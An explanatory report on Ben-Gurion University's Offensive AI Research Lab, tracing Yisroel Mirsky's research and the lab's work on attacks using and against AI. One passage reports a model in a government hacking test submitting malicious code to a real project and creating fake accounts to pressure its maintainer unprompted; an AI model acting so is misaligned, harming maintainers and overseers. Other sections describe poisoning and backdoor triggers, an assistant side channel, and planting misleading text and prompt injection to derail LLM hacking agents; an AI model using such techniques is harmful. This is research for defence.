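# The Offensive AI Research Lab at Ben-Gurion University: its founding, Yisroel Mirsky's background and its aims

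## How Yisroel Mirsky came to study AI as a weapon

The Offensive AI Research Lab at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Be'er Sheva, Israel, studies how attackers can use AI and how they can attack AI systems. Its head is Yisroel Mirsky, a computer security researcher who earned his doctorate at the university.

For several years before the lab began in 2020, Mirsky helped build attacks on computers and phone networks. These attacks didn't use AI, but he also wrote software that learns to detect attacks. He combined the two kinds of work in 2019, when he and three colleagues used AI to forge medical scans.

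### Heat, radio and emergency calls

Some organisations air-gap their most sensitive computers, so that they have no physical or logical link to less secure networks such as the internet. An attacker who infects one, say with a planted USB drive, still has no obvious way to get data out. Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion, looked for ways to do this, and Mirsky co-authored two of the papers on this research that came out in 2015.

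In *BitWhisper*, Guri, Monitz and colleagues (2015) used heat to pass data between two infected desktop computers standing side by side, one on an isolated network and the other on the internet. Malicious software on the first computer runs heavy calculations to warm its processor. Temperature sensors inside the second detect the change, and software there reads the rises and falls as ones and zeros. The channel worked in both directions at distances of up to 40 centimetres, and in one demonstration a command sent from one computer made the other aim and fire a toy rocket launcher. The channel carried one to eight bits an hour, so a single eight-bit character took at least an hour to send. This makes it practical for little more than a password or a short command.

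In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) got better results with radio. They wrote software that makes a computer's memory hardware emit signals at mobile-phone frequencies, which a hidden program in a nearby phone can pick up. With a dedicated receiver, the range exceeded 30 metres. Both methods require the attacker to already have software running inside the isolated network, and getting it there is a large part of the difficulty.

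Mirsky's third project with Guri, *9-1-1 DDoS* (Guri, Mirsky and Elovici, 2016), was presented at a conference in 2017. It studied a distributed denial-of-service attack on the US emergency number. In such an attack, many machines flood a service until it can no longer answer real users. American rules require mobile carriers to connect every 911 call without first checking that the caller is a subscriber. A phone normally identifies itself by a subscriber number on its SIM card and a device number in its hardware. The three researchers wrote malicious software for the chip that runs a phone's radio, which makes the phone call repeatedly under new random identities, so a blacklist can't block it.

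They tested the software on an old Motorola handset, using a small cellular network they had built in the lab, and then simulated the attack on a model of North Carolina's emergency system and its 188 call centres. Fewer than 6,000 infected phones, or about $100,000 worth of hardware, could block the state's service for days. So few phones were enough partly because 83% of the call centres depended on a single routing switch and many were already short of staff. The model used a survey from 2008, but the researchers checked it against a federal registry and found only one new call centre since. A weaker assumption is that someone could infect thousands of modern phones at the level of the radio chip, which the experiment with one old handset did not test.

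The three wrote that they wanted to help emergency organisations and lawmakers prevent such an attack. The stated purpose of a joint paper is weak evidence of what Mirsky personally wanted to work on. Guri is the first author of all three studies. Most of the papers Mirsky led in those years, as listed on Mirsky's site, were about detection.

### Learning what normal looks like

His doctorate was also about detection. Bracha Shapira and Yuval Elovici supervised his 2018 thesis at Ben-Gurion University, "Online Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Securing the Internet of Things". Elovici heads the university's cybersecurity research centre and co-authored all three attack papers.

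In machine learning, a program finds patterns in example data instead of following rules a person wrote. Anomaly detection is the branch of machine learning in which the program learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that departs from it. The Internet of Things consists of cameras, doorbells, thermostats and similar devices now connected to networks, usually with weak processors and little protection. "Online" in the title means that the program learns from each piece of data as it arrives and then discards it, so it can run on a cheap device with little memory.

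In *Kitsune*, published the same year, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) wanted to build an attack detector that an owner could plug into an ordinary router and that would need no examples of attacks. Earlier detectors built on neural networks (programs made of simple connected units, whose connection strengths change during training) needed an expert to collect and label such examples and a powerful computer to learn from them. They could also recognise only the kinds of attack in the examples.

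Kitsune processes traffic one packet at a time, a packet being the small unit in which data crosses a network. For each packet, it calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between that sender and the receiver, covering how large the packets are, how many there are and how evenly they arrive. The 115 statistics come from taking 23 measurements over each of five periods, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute. Kitsune then puts statistics that tend to rise and fall together into small groups and feeds each group into its own autoencoder.

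An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. This would be trivial if the network could simply copy, so its middle layer is narrower than its input, and the only way to get the numbers through is to learn how they usually relate to one another. Once trained on normal traffic, it reproduces normal traffic well. It does badly on traffic in which the usual relations no longer hold. Kitsune measures how badly with the root mean squared error:

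$$E = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots+(a_n-b_n)^2}{n}}$$

Here $E$ is the error, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the numbers that went in, and $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the numbers that came out.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one autoencoder represents the whole system. It handles three statistics, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: packet size, packet rate and the delay between packets. For an ordinary packet with values (0.50, 0.40, 0.30), the autoencoder returns (0.48, 0.41, 0.32). The squared differences add up to 0.0009, and dividing by three and taking the square root gives an error of about 0.017. When an attacker floods a camera, the packet rate jumps and the input becomes (0.50, 0.90, 0.30). That rate and delay never appeared together in training, and the autoencoder returns (0.50, 0.50, 0.40). The error is √(0.17/3), or about 0.24. If the largest error during training was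 0.05, the system raises an alert.

The real system has one more autoencoder, which takes in the errors of all the small ones and learns which combinations are normal, because some parts of a network are always noisy and some errors usually occur together. This last autoencoder's error is the final score. The user sets the threshold, and the simplest choice is the highest score seen in training, multiplied by a factor if the user wants fewer alarms.

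Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on two networks. They scanned, flooded and wiretapped a network of eight surveillance cameras and fed it false video. On the second network, made up of household devices, they released Mirai, real malware that takes over such devices. Each detector trained on the first million packets of a recording and was then tested on the rest. Kitsune beat two other online methods, one of them a successor to an algorithm Mirsky had published in 2015. It came close to, and sometimes beat, methods that could analyze a whole recording without time pressure. Splitting the work among 35 small autoencoders raised its speed on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, from about 1,000 packets a second to about 5,400.

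Kitsune treats the traffic it first learns from as clean, so if an intruder is already on the network when the owner installs it, it may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Mirsky and his colleagues discussed this weakness as a problem of adversarial machine learning, the study of security weaknesses in machine-learning systems. The discussion takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of a paper on another subject, but it shows that Mirsky was already thinking in 2018 about how someone would attack a system that learns. That year he also sat on a panel in Tokyo about the future of AI security.

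### Forging a scan

Mirsky's research turned to AI as an attacker's tool with *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). *CT-GAN* applied the same kind of technique used to make deepfakes to CT scans, the three-dimensional X-ray images that doctors use to find lung cancer, among other things. A deepfake is believable fake audio, video or imagery made by a deep-learning model, which is a neural network with many layers. In 2019 most people who had heard the word associated it with faces. One of the paper's four authors, Ilan Shelef, worked at Soroka University Medical Center, in the same city as Ben-Gurion University.

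The team used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, then a leading way to make fake images. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that improve by competing. The generator makes fakes, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real samples. A full lung scan has more than 157 million points, but the GANs of the time could handle only about two million, so the team worked on one small piece of the scan at a time. Their program cuts out a cube 32 points on each side, blanks a smaller cube in its centre, and has the generator fill the hole to match the surrounding tissue.

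The team trained two GANs to fill the hole. The first trained only on nodules between 10 and 16 millimetres across, which are large enough to suggest cancer, so it fills every hole with something similar. The second trained on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres, so it can erase cancer from a scan. The program then matches the result to the scan's grain and pastes it back. All the training material came from a free collection of 888 scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. No human has to touch up the image, so the program could run as malware inside a hospital.

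With a hospital's permission, the researchers waited one night for cleaning staff to open the doors, then hid a Raspberry Pi between a CT scanner and the hospital network. Installing it took 30 seconds. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also picked up the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 100 scans each. In the first trial, they diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Cancers had been added to 30 scans and real cancers removed from another 30, while 20 were authentic. In the second trial, they knew about the attack and looked for fakes among 20 scans. The paper contains more than one set of error rates, and they differ slightly.

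| Share of altered scans that misled the readers | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned: introduction | 99% | 94% |
| Not warned: results section | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Not warned: counts per patient, three radiologists | 89 of 90 (99%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Warned: introduction | 60% | 87% |
| Warned: results section | 70% | 90% |

Ben-Gurion University (2019) used the figures from the introduction in its announcement, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the 60% and 87%. In the first trial, the discrepancy is trivial for added cancers, and for removed cancers the raw counts support 90%, which is still a very high rate of deception. The figures from the second trial deserve less weight because it had only five scans of each kind and three readers, so a single judgement moves the rate by almost seven points.

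The team also tested the altered scans on an AI lung-cancer screening program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. The program found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and found none in 26 of the 30 from which the team had removed tumours. CT-GAN therefore used AI to carry out an attack that also worked against AI, and the lab would later group both kinds of attack under one name.

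The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, using software to paste ready-made tumours into healthy scans. The one radiologist who looked at them spotted all ten, but also called three authentic scans fake. The GAN evidently made the forgeries more convincing. Agreement among the study's three readers is thin evidence about radiologists in general, although Mirsky and colleagues argued that the three agreed so closely that more readers would not have changed the outcome.

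The researchers told Zetter (2019), writing in *The Washington Post*, that they had made the malware to draw attention to serious weaknesses in medical imaging equipment and the networks behind it. Mirsky also told Fischer (2019), in *Researchers orchestrate malware attack to expose imaging vulnerabilities*, that until AI screening programs could withstand such attacks, doctors had to double-check the programs' decisions and should use them to assist with detection, not hand it over to them. The team proposed two old remedies, encrypting the hospital's internal traffic and having the scanner add a digital signature to every image so that any change shows. In 2025, Mirsky and three colleagues published a method for detecting medical deepfakes.

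### Georgia Tech and the founding of the lab

After his doctorate, Mirsky spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Wenke Lee, a professor of computer security at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Their best-known joint work is a survey, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020). In it, they explained how systems for creating and detecting deepfakes work, where existing defences fell short and what needed more research. They traced the problem to 2018, when it became clear how easily people could use the technology to impersonate politicians or defame private individuals.

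The rest of the Georgia Tech work was defensive. In *DeepReflect*, Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) built a tool to help analysts work out what a piece of malware does, which can take hours of reading machine code. Like Kitsune, it uses an autoencoder. Because the autoencoder has learned to reproduce the code of harmless programs, it reproduces unfamiliar, malicious parts poorly, which shows the analyst what to read first. The tool needs no labelled examples of malicious code, but it raised many false alarms. In *Anomaly Detection Method of Malicious Function Based on Binary Reconstruction*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) detected the same share of malicious functions with a false-alarm rate almost 16 percentage points lower.

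*VulChecker* (Mirsky, Macon and colleagues, 2023) detects flaws in software before anyone exploits them. It turns source code into a graph of instructions and the links between them, cuts out the portion relevant to a possible flaw, and classifies that portion with a neural network that passes information along the links. It identifies the exact instruction and the type of flaw, whereas earlier deep-learning tools could only point to a whole function or a larger stretch of code. It also found an exploitable flaw that nobody had reported before.

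Around the time the lab was founded, Mirsky was working on both defence and attack, including attacks on AI. In 2020 he co-wrote a study with Ben Nassi and others of "phantoms", images shown for a split second that a car's driver-assistance system mistakes for real objects.

According to the lab's page *What is Offensive AI?*, the lab was founded in 2020. Mirsky's stated reason for having it is to do research that helps the world prepare for AI-based attacks. The order of his papers suggests that he was led to it by CT-GAN, the earliest attack study on his list of selected publications with him as first author, and by the deepfake survey that followed.

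The lab seems to be older than Mirsky's full return to Israel. In April 2019 Ben-Gurion University still introduced him as a researcher and project manager on its staff. If his two years in Atlanta began after that, they lasted until at least 2021, and he founded the lab partway through them. His affiliations fit this reading. The 2020 survey and the 2021 DeepReflect paper both place him at Georgia Tech and Ben-Gurion. The website of the RSA Conference, where he spoke in 2021, lists him as "Postdoctoral Fellow, Georgia Tech" and, just below, "Tenure-Track Lecturer at Ben-Gurion University". The Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program, which funds the lab, announced that he had joined the Ben-Gurion faculty. Neither the undated announcement nor his own biography gives the year, but around 2021 is a fair guess.

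That would also explain why *Using AI as an offensive cyber weapon*, an account of a November 2022 visit published on the site Security Boulevard, called the lab "newly created" when it was two years old. The lab was a few offices away from the university's air-gap researchers. By then, Mirsky's group was showing guests a program that could hold a conversation in someone's voice after hearing a few seconds of it.

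## What the lab means by offensive AI

Mirsky, Demontis and nine colleagues (2023) defined the lab's central term, offensive AI, as "the use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious task". Their paper, *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, is about how AI could help people attack organisations. The co-authors include Yuval Elovici, who co-supervised Mirsky's doctorate, and Wenke Lee, with whom he worked in Atlanta.

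"Use" means attacking with AI, such as running a phone scam with a cloned voice. "Abuse" means attacking an AI system, such as by corrupting the examples from which a spam filter learns. Researchers usually call the study of attacks on AI adversarial machine learning.

The definition also covers attacks that people could carry out by hand, if AI makes them easier. Mirsky and colleagues found three reasons for an attacker to use AI: it lets a small team reach more targets, saves time, and makes each attempt more likely to work. Phishing, which means tricking people into handing over money or information with a false message or call, benefits in all three ways when software can write the messages and make the calls.

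### AI as the tool

The study lists five tasks that AI can do for an attacker. Analysis means extracting insight from data or from another AI model. Some tools explain why a malware detector flagged a file, and an attacker can use them to learn which parts to disguise. Prediction means estimating something unknown from data the attacker already has. A phone's motion sensors pick up small movements as its owner types, and a model can use them to infer which keys the owner pressed.

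Retrieval means finding what matches a query, such as one person's face across hacked surveillance cameras, or posts by an unhappy employee who might help an intruder. In decision making, AI plans or coordinates an operation. It might choose a route through a network, or let a botnet (a group of hijacked computers) act together without waiting for commands.

Generation means creating content that resembles the real thing. Deepfakes are the best-known example and Mirsky's forged CT scans are another, but the content doesn't have to fool a human. Programs can learn from leaked passwords to generate likely new ones, or disguise stolen data as ordinary traffic when it leaves a network.

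One attack can combine several tasks. A criminal might use retrieval to find out who works with whom at a company, prediction to pick the employee most likely to fall for a trick, and generation to imitate a colleague's voice in a call to that employee.

### AI as the target

Mirsky and colleagues described five ways to attack AI, three of which change the model itself. An attacker who can alter the training data can make the model useless or teach it a hidden trigger, so that a malware detector, for example, passes any file containing a certain pattern. An attacker who can alter the training code, perhaps in a free software library that many developers share, can plant the same kind of flaw without touching the data. The third way is to tamper with a finished model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and wait for others to download the model.

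The other two routes leave the model as it is. In one, the attacker changes the inputs, rewording a malicious email until the filter accepts it or altering a few pixels so that a face-recognition system fails. In the other, the attacker sends the model many questions and can use its responses to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to build a copy of the model.

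How much the attacker knows about the target matters too. Mirsky and colleagues thought an attacker was unlikely to know everything about a system, though researchers test that case because it shows the worst possible outcome. An attacker with only partial knowledge can build a stand-in model and practise on it, since an attack that works on one model often works on another. Free software for many of these attacks is available online, so the attacker needn't be an expert in machine learning.

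### Where the definition stops

On its page *What is Offensive AI?*, the Offensive AI Research Lab says the term covers both attacks using AI and attacks on AI. On its home page, the lab defines the term just as broadly, but then describes its own work as the study of "how adversaries use AI to enhance their attacks". Read literally, that leaves out attacks on AI. This is probably loose wording, because on the *What is Offensive AI?* page the lab also invites applications from people who "just want to exploit machine learning models".

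A scam that uses a cloned voice clearly fits the definition, because a criminal is using AI to steal. In 2019, according to the study, a fraudster used a fake voice to cheat a chief executive out of $240,000.

Definitions of offensive AI differ on whether it includes attacks against AI systems. Suppose a company's malware detector keeps learning from new files, and an attacker poisons it by feeding it doctored files until it lets real malware through. Mirsky's definition counts this as offensive AI even if the attacker used no AI, because the attacker abused an AI system. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) also uses the term for both attacks that use AI and attacks against it. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) uses "offensive AI" only when AI is the means of attack and "adversarial AI" when it is the target.

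The broad definition suits a lab that works on both attacks using AI and attacks on AI. Some attacks are both, as when a program generates scans that fool an AI screening tool. The drawback is that the two kinds of attack need different defences. For attacks using AI, Mirsky and colleagues recommended showing staff what AI-powered deception looks like and developing better deepfake detection. For attacks on AI, they wanted developers to include security tests and monitoring when they build and run models.

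The definition doesn't clearly cover an AI system that acts maliciously when no human attacker wants it to. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against misuse, but it wrote that the behaviour appeared "without specific prompting".

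"Use" and "abuse" both suggest a person with a purpose, and here the people in charge were running a safety test. The study lists mostly people and organisations as possible attackers, such as criminals, states, employees and competitors. It also includes botnets and worms (programs that spread by themselves), but somebody has to release those. One could call the AI agent itself the user, though Mirsky and colleagues didn't discuss that possibility. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* has an even clearer boundary, since it requires intent and excludes negligence.

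### The 32 capabilities and the panel

Five academic teams studied what attackers could do with AI by dividing up ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue splits an attack on an organisation into 14 steps, from gathering information to doing damage. Security specialists call such a sequence a cyber kill chain, because a defender who breaks it early stops the later steps. The teams looked for ways AI had helped or could help attackers at each step, then checked one another's work.

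They selected 225 papers, grouped them by what an attacker would gain, and compared the result with real incidents. They identified 32 capabilities in seven groups: automation, campaign resilience (keeping tools and footholds working for longer), credential theft, exploit development (finding software flaws to attack), information gathering, social engineering (deceiving people) and stealth. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) gives the number as 33, apparently from a draft that Mirsky's group posted in July 2021.

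A capability that works in a research paper may be impractical in a real attack, so Mirsky and colleagues asked 35 people to rate all 32 capabilities. Sixteen worked in academia and 19 in industry or government, and all had at least two years' experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The questionnaire had 204 questions and took 30 to 60 minutes.

For each capability, the panel gave four ratings from 1 to 7, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They combined the ratings in a threat score:

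$$T = H \times \frac{\frac{1}{2}(P + A)}{D}$$

Here $P$ is the attacker's profit from using AI instead of other methods, $A$ is how easy the attack is to achieve, $D$ is how easy it is to defeat, and $H$ is the harm it does. A score above 1 counts as a significant threat, and 19 of the 32 capabilities scored above 1.

With invented ratings of 0.8 for profit, 0.6 for achievability, 0.8 for harm and 0.4 for defeatability, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.4. If the panel raises the defeatability rating to 0.6, a change of only 1.2 points on the original seven-point scale, the score drops to 0.93 and the threat no longer counts as significant. The cut-off comes from the formula, not from records of real attacks, so the order of the threats is more informative than the figure of 19.

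| Rank | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 2 | Spear phishing (aimed at one person) | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | Phishing campaigns | Target selection |
| 4 | Building fake personas | Spear phishing |
| 5 | Finding software flaws | Mining public information |
| 6 | Reverse engineering | Finding software flaws |
| 7 | Evading intrusion detection | Spying |
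| 8 | Mining public information | Building fake personas |
| 9 | Guessing passwords | Phishing campaigns |
| 10 | Customising attacks | Stealing AI models |

Both groups ranked impersonation first, and six of the ten entries appear on both lists. They differed most on biometric spoofing (fooling a fingerprint, face or voice check), which academics ranked second and industry left out of its top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggested that academics know the weaknesses of the machine learning behind these checks, while few organisations rely on biometrics for defence. They also reported that the theft of AI models ranked third overall, which is hard to reconcile with the lists, since academics ranked it tenth and industry didn't include it.

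The panel then rated two statements about each of the 14 attack steps, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree): that AI serves the attacker better than conventional methods, and that AI helps the attacker more than the defender. On average, the panel thought AI helped attackers most in the first three steps, when they gather information, prepare their tools and get into the target's network. Attackers can do much of this work, including testing their models, outside that network.

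The panel also gave attackers the advantage at most steps. It favoured defenders at three steps, when an intruder runs malicious code, tries to keep a foothold, or tries to gain higher access rights. The researchers attribute this to defenders being able to train and test AI on the organisation's own network, which an intruder can't do. The defenders' advantage was small, about half a point at most. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations (the spread of answers around the average) from about 1.2 to 1.8. With 35 people, that makes each average uncertain by 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the panel only leaned towards the defenders.

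A panel like this can show what well-informed people were worried about, but not how often an attack happens or how well it works. Both groups ranked impersonation first, which is the panel's firmest result because they disagreed about so much else. The panel wasn't very independent of the researchers who ran it. Participants read about the threat of offensive AI to organisations before they answered. Every institution the researchers belonged to, except Ben-Gurion, is also listed as a place where panellists worked. The acknowledgements thank 14 panellists by name, including Evan Downing, who was lead author on DeepReflect, a malware-analysis paper he wrote with Mirsky.

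Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of evidence in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They applied a common set of criteria to 95 research papers, 38 briefings from industry events such as the hacking conference Black Hat, the answers of 549 people with varied backgrounds, and the opinions of 12 experts. They considered risks to people in general, whereas Mirsky and colleagues dealt only with organisations.

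*SoK* had more respondents than Mirsky's panel but only about a third as many experts. Laypeople can report what they fear or have come across, but most can't judge how hard it is to poison a malware detector. The industry briefings add more than the extra respondents do, because Mirsky's team reviewed mainly academic papers. There is some overlap with Mirsky's circle, since one of the 16 authors, Ben Nassi, worked with him on the study of phantom images.

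### The forecasts so far

Mirsky and colleagues expected deepfake phishing to increase because they thought the technology was mature, hard to counter, quick to use, good at exploiting trust, and new enough to catch defenders off guard. They had only a few real cases as evidence. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the only offensive uses of AI publicly disclosed by then were experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for weaknesses so they can be fixed.

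The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of about $893 million. These made up roughly 2% of all the complaints the bureau's internet crime centre received that year and 4% of the losses. CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) notes that this was the first IC3 annual report with a section on AI. The report warned that criminals could imitate executives in emails and clone their voices to demand payments.

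These figures fit the forecast, but they are a first count, so they can't show an increase. They also don't measure deepfake phishing of organisations. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. That leaves about $261 million for all other AI-related crime, including fake calls to companies. The FBI acknowledged that the true total may be higher. Victims who never realised that a voice was fake would have no reason to mention AI.

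The second forecast was that AI would not soon work its way through an organisation's network by itself. Mirsky and colleagues thought the technology was too immature to produce agents that could carry out an attack without supervision or help. They expected more incidents over the next few years, but only at the beginning and end of an attack. They reasoned that AI couldn't effectively learn new tasks on its own, and that attackers knew too little about a target's network to train a model for it in advance. They also thought a large model would be easy to notice if an intruder moved it into the network.

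Their manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, just as ChatGPT became public. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Developers later turned such models into agents that use software tools step by step to reach a goal. These agents don't need special training for each network. They can also run on outside computers and send only their commands into the network, which largely avoids the problem of hiding a large model there.

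In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the network was small and weakly defended. By December the institute had a much harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

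Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, so they were working out unfamiliar problems as they went, which Mirsky and colleagues had thought AI couldn't do.

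The forecast therefore failed after a little over three years, at least in simulation. The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Without defenders, the test couldn't show whether the panel was right that they have the advantage once an intruder is inside.

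## Why the lab studies attacks first, and how its aims have widened

The Offensive AI Research Lab argues on its website that researchers should find attacks before criminals do. It says that criminals will use AI regardless of what ethical researchers do, and that defenders are "grossly unprepared". If researchers can anticipate the attackers' next move, the lab argues, defenders can act before they are drawn into a reactive arms race, patching one hole after another.

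The first premise has become easier to defend since 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* could cite only researchers' own experiments. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used large language models (LLMs) to speed up familiar work, such as writing malware and phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Two cases from July 2026 went further. In one, an LLM carried out an entire ransomware operation for the first time on record. In the other, someone hacked Thailand's finance ministry with an open-source program that lets a model work by itself. The Thai case also suggests an objection to the premise, because if criminals depend on tools that other people publish, what researchers do matters a good deal.

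To support its second premise, the lab quotes the US National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the American government wasn't ready to defend the country in the AI era. That judgement is old and concerns one government, so a new attack that works on many real products at once would be better evidence. An attack that ordinary defences already stop would count against the premise.

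The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe an arms race that didn't happen. It is wrong if attackers get round a planned defence as quickly as they get round a patch. The lab wants to put attackers at a disadvantage as well as patch weaknesses, so its projects can fairly be judged by whether any advantage they give defenders lasts.

The conclusion also needs a premise that the lab doesn't state, which is that publishing an attack helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

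### Asking a caller to sing

Most audio deepfake detectors identify a fake voice by its flaws. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) expected those flaws to disappear as the technology improved, and noted that the noise and compression of a phone call can hide other traces. They proposed asking a suspicious caller to hum a tune, sing, or clap while talking. The name comes from the website test that asks visitors to do something hard for software, such as reading distorted letters.

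A live voice deepfake converts the attacker's speech into someone else's voice, a fraction of a second at a time. Developers train these models on ordinary speech. An attacker might find 20 minutes of a manager talking, but probably not 20 minutes of humming. The models often distort sounds they weren't trained to produce.

In the full system, the caller says their name, then hears a randomly chosen instruction and a tone. They have to start responding within about a second, which leaves no time to prepare a better fake. Three programs check whether the recording sounds real, whether it contains the task, and whether the voice matches the one that gave the name. The last check is meant to catch an attacker who switches off the voice model and does the task in their own voice. It works worst for humming and coughing, which carry little of a person's identity.

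The team first measured the threat by playing 41 volunteers 90 short clips, 60 of them produced by five voice models. The best model's clips fooled people 46% of the time, where being fooled meant rating a fake about as highly as that person usually rated real voices. That is a high rate for listeners who were expecting fakes, but it is more modest than the claim in the paper's abstract that most volunteers couldn't tell real from fake.

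To test the defence, the team recorded 20 people doing nine tasks and made fake versions with the best of the five models. The system was right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, while the best existing detector was right 71% of the time on ordinary speech. One of the five detectors did worse on every task than on ordinary speech, so combining three checks may matter as much as using tasks such as singing.

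These numbers are now dated, since the five voice models are from 2019 to 2021 and every fake in the final test came from one of them. *DF-Captcha* (2022), a forerunner of the paper, argued that defenders have the advantage because inventing a challenge is easier than building a deepfake model. This is true only while each model is good at little besides speech. A model that could also handle singing and background noise would defeat many challenges at once, and Yasur and colleagues warned that future models might not have the same limits.

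### Guessing encrypted replies from their size

Encryption scrambles a message's content but usually leaves its size visible. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used these sizes to guess what AI assistants were telling people. An assistant writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text roughly as long as a word, and many services sent each token as soon as the model produced it. Someone watching the traffic, for instance on the same network or at an internet provider, could work out how many characters each token had. This kind of leak, which comes from how a system behaves rather than from the content of its messages, is called a side channel.

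Lengths alone leave a huge number of possibilities. Even if an eavesdropper knows that the first noun in "She has a ... and a ..." has four letters and the second has five, nearly 800,000 grammatical completions remain. The team therefore trained LLMs to turn sequences of lengths into sentences, using the previous guess as context. It also trained the models on an assistant's past replies, because those replies are highly repetitive.

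The published paper reports reconstructing 27% of responses and inferring the topic of 53%. The March 2024 preprint gives 29% and 55%, and its detailed results show that those figures cover only the first sentence, or segment, of each reply. For whole replies, Weiss and colleagues inferred the topic 38% of the time and came very close to the original about 5% of the time. The test for a correct topic was also generous. It counted as a success a guess that certain foods help with weight loss and inflammation, when the assistant had written that they help with mental focus and productivity.

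The researchers contacted the vendors they had listed as vulnerable or possibly vulnerable, including Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies. According to Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, its engineers reproduced the team's examples, but the accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. They still thought the risk worth fixing, so they added padding of random length to each message, both in Cloudflare's own AI service and in a gateway that relays other companies' models. They had seen no malicious use of the leak. Kaspersky's *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot* reports that OpenAI added padding too.

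There is good evidence that defenders were unprepared. Researchers showed in 2012 that message sizes could expose encrypted web traffic, yet more than a decade later the same kind of leak affected products from OpenAI, Microsoft and many smaller companies.

The fixes didn't end the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft used the size and timing of encrypted replies to recognise a conversation's topic without reconstructing any words. They mixed 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal with 11,716 unrelated questions, and tested 28 models. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with almost no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. Padding, sending tokens in groups and adding dummy packets each reduced the leak, but none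 stopped it. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* reports that McDonald and Bar Or told providers about the leak in June 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that deployed fixes, while others declined.

This is mixed evidence for the third premise. Weiss and colleagues got at least two companies to act, apparently before criminals had used the leak, as the lab intended. But the companies responded with a patch, and within 20 months other researchers had published a related attack. That looks much like the arms race the lab hoped to prevent, except that researchers made both discoveries.

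### Planting traps for AI hackers

The lab came closer to a lasting advantage with *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), which presents a defence against LLM agents that break into networks. These agents read whatever they find, including file names, logs and web pages, and tend to treat it as true. Defenders can therefore mislead them by planting false text where it won't confuse their own staff.

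A "cloak" hides what is valuable. For example, a log entry that lists all known flaws as fixed can make an agent stop looking for them. "Honey" is bait, such as a fake password containing special characters that a person and an LLM copy differently, so that a login attempt shows which of the two is in the network. A "trap" wastes the agent's time or breaks its reasoning. In one trap, three files point to one another in a loop. An agent running on GPT-4o kept following them, and began to hallucinate hidden files after three rounds and hidden passwords after eight. Other traps get the agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's computer. Only one of the 15 techniques needs prompt injection, which is giving the model an instruction disguised as data.

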